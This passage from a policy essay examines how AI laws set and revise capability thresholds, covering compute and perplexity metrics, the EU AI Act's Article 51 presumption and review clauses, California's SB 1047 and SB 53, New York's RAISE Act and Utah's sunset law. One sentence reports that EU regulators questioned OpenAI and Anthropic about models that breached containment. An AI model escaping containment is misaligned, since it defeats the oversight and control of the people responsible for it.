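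Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check the figure. They cite New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an AI rule applied to them, and widespread non-compliance followed. Compute is harder to check than its supporters suggest, because doing so may require access to a company's computing records, whereas another laboratory can sometimes repeat a risk test. They conclude that a law should not use training compute alone, and that compute, if used at all, is probably best used as an initial filter. They also want regulators to be able to replace the metric itself, since a power to change only the number, for example from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, would not help if FLOP became the wrong measure.

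### Perplexity

One possible replacement is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the next word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely ones. Developers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared metric for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems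 once that loss fell to about 0.76 (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*).

A perplexity limit is attractive to drafters because it measures the result of the main training run rather than its inputs. If a better algorithm produces the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model still reaches the limit. This would address much of the second failure, in which capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

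Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures loss on its own private code, so one company's 0.76 can't be compared with another's. A regulator could presumably fix that with a secret test text of its own. Kaplan's other objection is harder to address. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. A limit on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's index, but the faster progress since reasoning models arrived is further evidence that reinforcement learning adds capability. Perplexity misses those gains, as does a count of the main run's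 compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute holds up better against this evidence than one might expect, because they recommend it only as a first filter. They accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger better, but nobody can yet measure those easily and early enough to use them as a filter. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown before release. They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model. They expected better methods to weaken the link between compute and capability only gradually, which looks too optimistic after GPT-5. However, a filter only has to put the models that matter on the right side of the threshold, even if it ranks models incorrectly.

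How much harm the errors do depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, including 100 unremarkable models does little harm, and the drafter can set the threshold low enough to allow for better methods. If crossing it triggers a ban or an expensive set of safeguards, each unnecessary inclusion is harmful, and there will be pressure to raise the threshold just as capable models are appearing below it. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

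None of these measurements shows how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Kumar and Manning's forecast is useful for planning an agency's staffing in 2028, but it would be the same if all 165 models were harmless, or if the first dangerous one needed only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Heim and Koessler say that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain. Even OpenAI's 0.76 only marks a point at which models became good at mathematics, and the company could identify it only after its models had passed it.

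## How update, review and sunset clauses have worked in the EU and US states

In 2023, nobody knew how much compute makes a model dangerous. The EU's legislators therefore put a provisional compute threshold in the AI Act and told the Commission to update it as the technology changed, but the threshold is still the same three years later.

### From a count of operations to systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, such as assessing dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Because measuring capabilities is slow and contested, Article 51 adds a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once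 its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

A provider can rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class. The provider bears the burden of proof throughout, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters did not expect many ordinary models to leave the class this way.

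The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include test results and the number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. Designation lets the Commission cover capable models that needed little compute, without changing the threshold.

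Under Article 51(3), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds themselves "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, but on Heim and Koessler's analysis these justify moving the thresholds in opposite directions. Under the related recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which also leaves open whether they should be raised or lowered.

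The law firm Pinsent Masons calls Article 51(3) a statutory duty, and the word "shall" supports that reading. But the duty has no deadline. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled for Sweden against the Commission, which had missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The court rejected the Commission's argument that it first needed an impact assessment. The missed deadline made that breach easy to establish, whereas a government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary".

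EU legislators do set deadlines for some duties. Their 2026 amendments to the AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, require a different set of delegated acts, on overlaps with product-safety law, by 2 August 2027.

### Two years of requests for a new threshold

In January 2025 the French government wanted a new threshold by 2 August, when the rules on general-purpose models would start to apply, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). In July MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. By then France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported a revision. The Commission could draw on research too. Its Joint Research Centre lists six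 expert reports on classifying general-purpose models, including one about training compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). No delegated act followed the planned September briefing.

In an internal list of priorities from February 2026, the Commission moved down the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). LexisNexis' summary of the same report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. This is odd, because a higher threshold would leave more models to be caught by designation, making the criteria more important. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still promised nothing. By then, observers expected tens of models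 to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within months.

The threshold in Article 51 had not changed when the Commission gained its power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission's online text of the Act, current to 27 July, marks every passage that the 2026 amendments changed, and Article 51 has no such mark. The Parliament and the Council therefore also left the figure unchanged when they amended the Act. Since 2 August, the Commission has announced no delegated act on the threshold and has not confirmed designating any model. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, so any designation should eventually become public.

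The alert system behind designation also started late. The scientific panel took office in June 2026, ten months after the rules began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November members were still scoping their first work, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. They had already contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment. The Commission's account does not mention the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories worry that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures.

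There are defensible reasons to keep the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. A stable number lets developers know in advance which models it covers, and it would have been awkward to free a batch of models from safety duties after the break-ins of summer 2026. But the Commission has not published any such reasons, and Article 51(3) does not require it to, so outsiders can't tell whether it decided to keep the number or simply never made a decision.

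Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in the first week of January 2027, the objection period under Article 97 would normally delay any change until April, and possibly until July.

### A figure that rose tenfold in three months

The Commission quickly changed a related number that was not subject to that procedure and did not require a vote. The Act does not specify how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", so the Commission supplied a figure in guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation and final versions, gives 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for the working paper that went out for consultation in spring 2025. The final guidelines of 18 July use 10<sup>23</sup>, and count a model only if it can also generate language, or images or video from text.

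The guidelines also contain a threshold that adjusts automatically. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the threshold is higher for models that took more compute to train.

The weakness of this method is that guidelines do not bind the courts. A developer that used 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP has good reason to think that the Commission will not pursue it, but a judge could still find that its model is general-purpose. A later Commission could also lower the figure as quickly as this one raised it. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is far harder to change, so developers can rely on it.

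### Reviewing rules before they apply

As enacted in 2024, the Act also requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, according to the Commission's *Article 112* page. The Commission must report by August 2028 on larger questions, such as whether the high-risk list needs entirely new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. None of these review requirements mentions the compute threshold.

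The first yearly assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary. To prepare it, officials consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database built mostly on press coverage. They judged about 30% of the incidents worth a closer look. The incident data ended in May 2025, so even the most recent incidents were almost a year old when the report was published.

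The report identifies one potential gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Otherwise it mostly lists things to watch, including chatbots that offer therapy and software that screens tenants. One member state had suggested banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered this well enough for now. Most governments told the Commission it was too early to judge. That was a reasonable view, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody was enforcing the bans.

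Legislators did close the gap with a new prohibition that covers "nudification" apps and takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. I doubt that the review clause led to this change, because the report appeared only seven weeks before the final amending law, when legislators were already working on the problem. Public anger over sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had brought it to their attention in January.

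Legislators have since postponed the rules for the uses on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027, so the 2026 and 2027 assessments will again evaluate a list that no company has yet had to follow.

### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

That postponement is the clearest case so far of harm from leaving detail for later. The AI Act states many of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and relies on technical standards to define them in practice. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply.

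The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records the delays to the standards. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules should have started to apply. The rest are still in development.

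In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start date to the standards. The rules for listed uses would have applied six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than December 2027. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A fixed date is easier to plan around than one that depends on an official's announcement, which is the usual argument for bright lines. But the amendments took effect on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared for August had already spent money that those betting on a delay had saved.

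Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU only gained time, since the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The criticism about time can hold even if those demands are reasonable. Postponing the deadline does not ensure that the standards will be ready, and if CEN and CENELEC are late again, legislators will face the same decision in the autumn of 2027.

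The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### California and New York

California's legislature has tried a strong update clause and then a weak one. The strong one was in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

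Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and he called adaptability critical. The bill's yearly update would not have solved this problem, because the agency could have changed only the compute figure. The $100 million cost threshold would have remained in the statute, adjusted for inflation, so lowering the compute threshold would not have extended the bill to cheaper models, however capable they were.

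Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish certain safety information, and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General update by regulation which developers the law covers. The final version instead requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

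The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the same day on which SB 1047 would have required new regulations. At the start of December 2026 the department still had time to meet that deadline, so it was too early to judge how well the clause works. Even if the department reports on time and the legislature passes a bill on the recommendations during 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, by which time the largest training runs could be four or five times bigger.

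New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its scope using a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and tests based on the cost of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments of March 2026 brought the act close to California's SB 53 and replaced the cost test for large developers with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The act applies from 1 January 2027.

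The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules. A general rulemaking power lets an agency fill in details but does not ordinarily let it replace a number that the legislature enacted, so changing the 10<sup>26</sup> figure would most likely take another statute. New York's legislature did replace a whole metric within a year, a bigger change than most delegated-update clauses would permit, but it did so because the governor's signature depended on it.

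### Utah's one-year law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. It required businesses to disclose in some situations that a customer was dealing with generative AI, and it set up a state AI office with a program for testing new rules. In March 2025, the state postponed the expiry to 1 July 2027. A separate law from the same session narrowed the disclosure duties, mainly to cases where a customer clearly asks and to sensitive dealings with licensed professionals.

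Utah's sunset clause worked as supporters of such clauses hope, since legislators had to return to the law and kept it in a lighter form. But they had less than a year of experience to go on, much like the governments that the Commission consulted for its first review. Renewal was also easy because the law was modest and had few determined opponents. A sunset clause on expensive duties for the largest developers would give well-funded opponents a date to organize around, and Utah's experience does not show whether those duties would survive.

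### Evidence from outside AI law

These cases are too few and too recent to give a success rate for any type of clause. The EU has had the power to change its threshold since August 2024, only one yearly review is complete, and California's update clauses have never operated. The cases show that a power to update can go unused while governments ask for its use, but not why. The vague wording of Article 51(3), the politics of 2026 and a sound judgment that the threshold should stay low would each have produced the same result.

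EU law in general provides a larger sample. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, examined how the Commission reviews existing laws. It found that the system was well managed overall and compared well with those of the member states. Its main criticism of review clauses was their wording. The institutions had no shared definitions, and it was often unclear what kind of review a clause required or when. The Court recommended common drafting guidance for the Commission, the Parliament and the Council.

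They also found that the Parliament and the Council seldom responded directly to the reports. Article 112 avoids much of the first problem because nearly every duty it sets has a subject and a date. The lack of response is harder to fix through drafting, and California's legislature is also free not to respond to its department's yearly recommendations.
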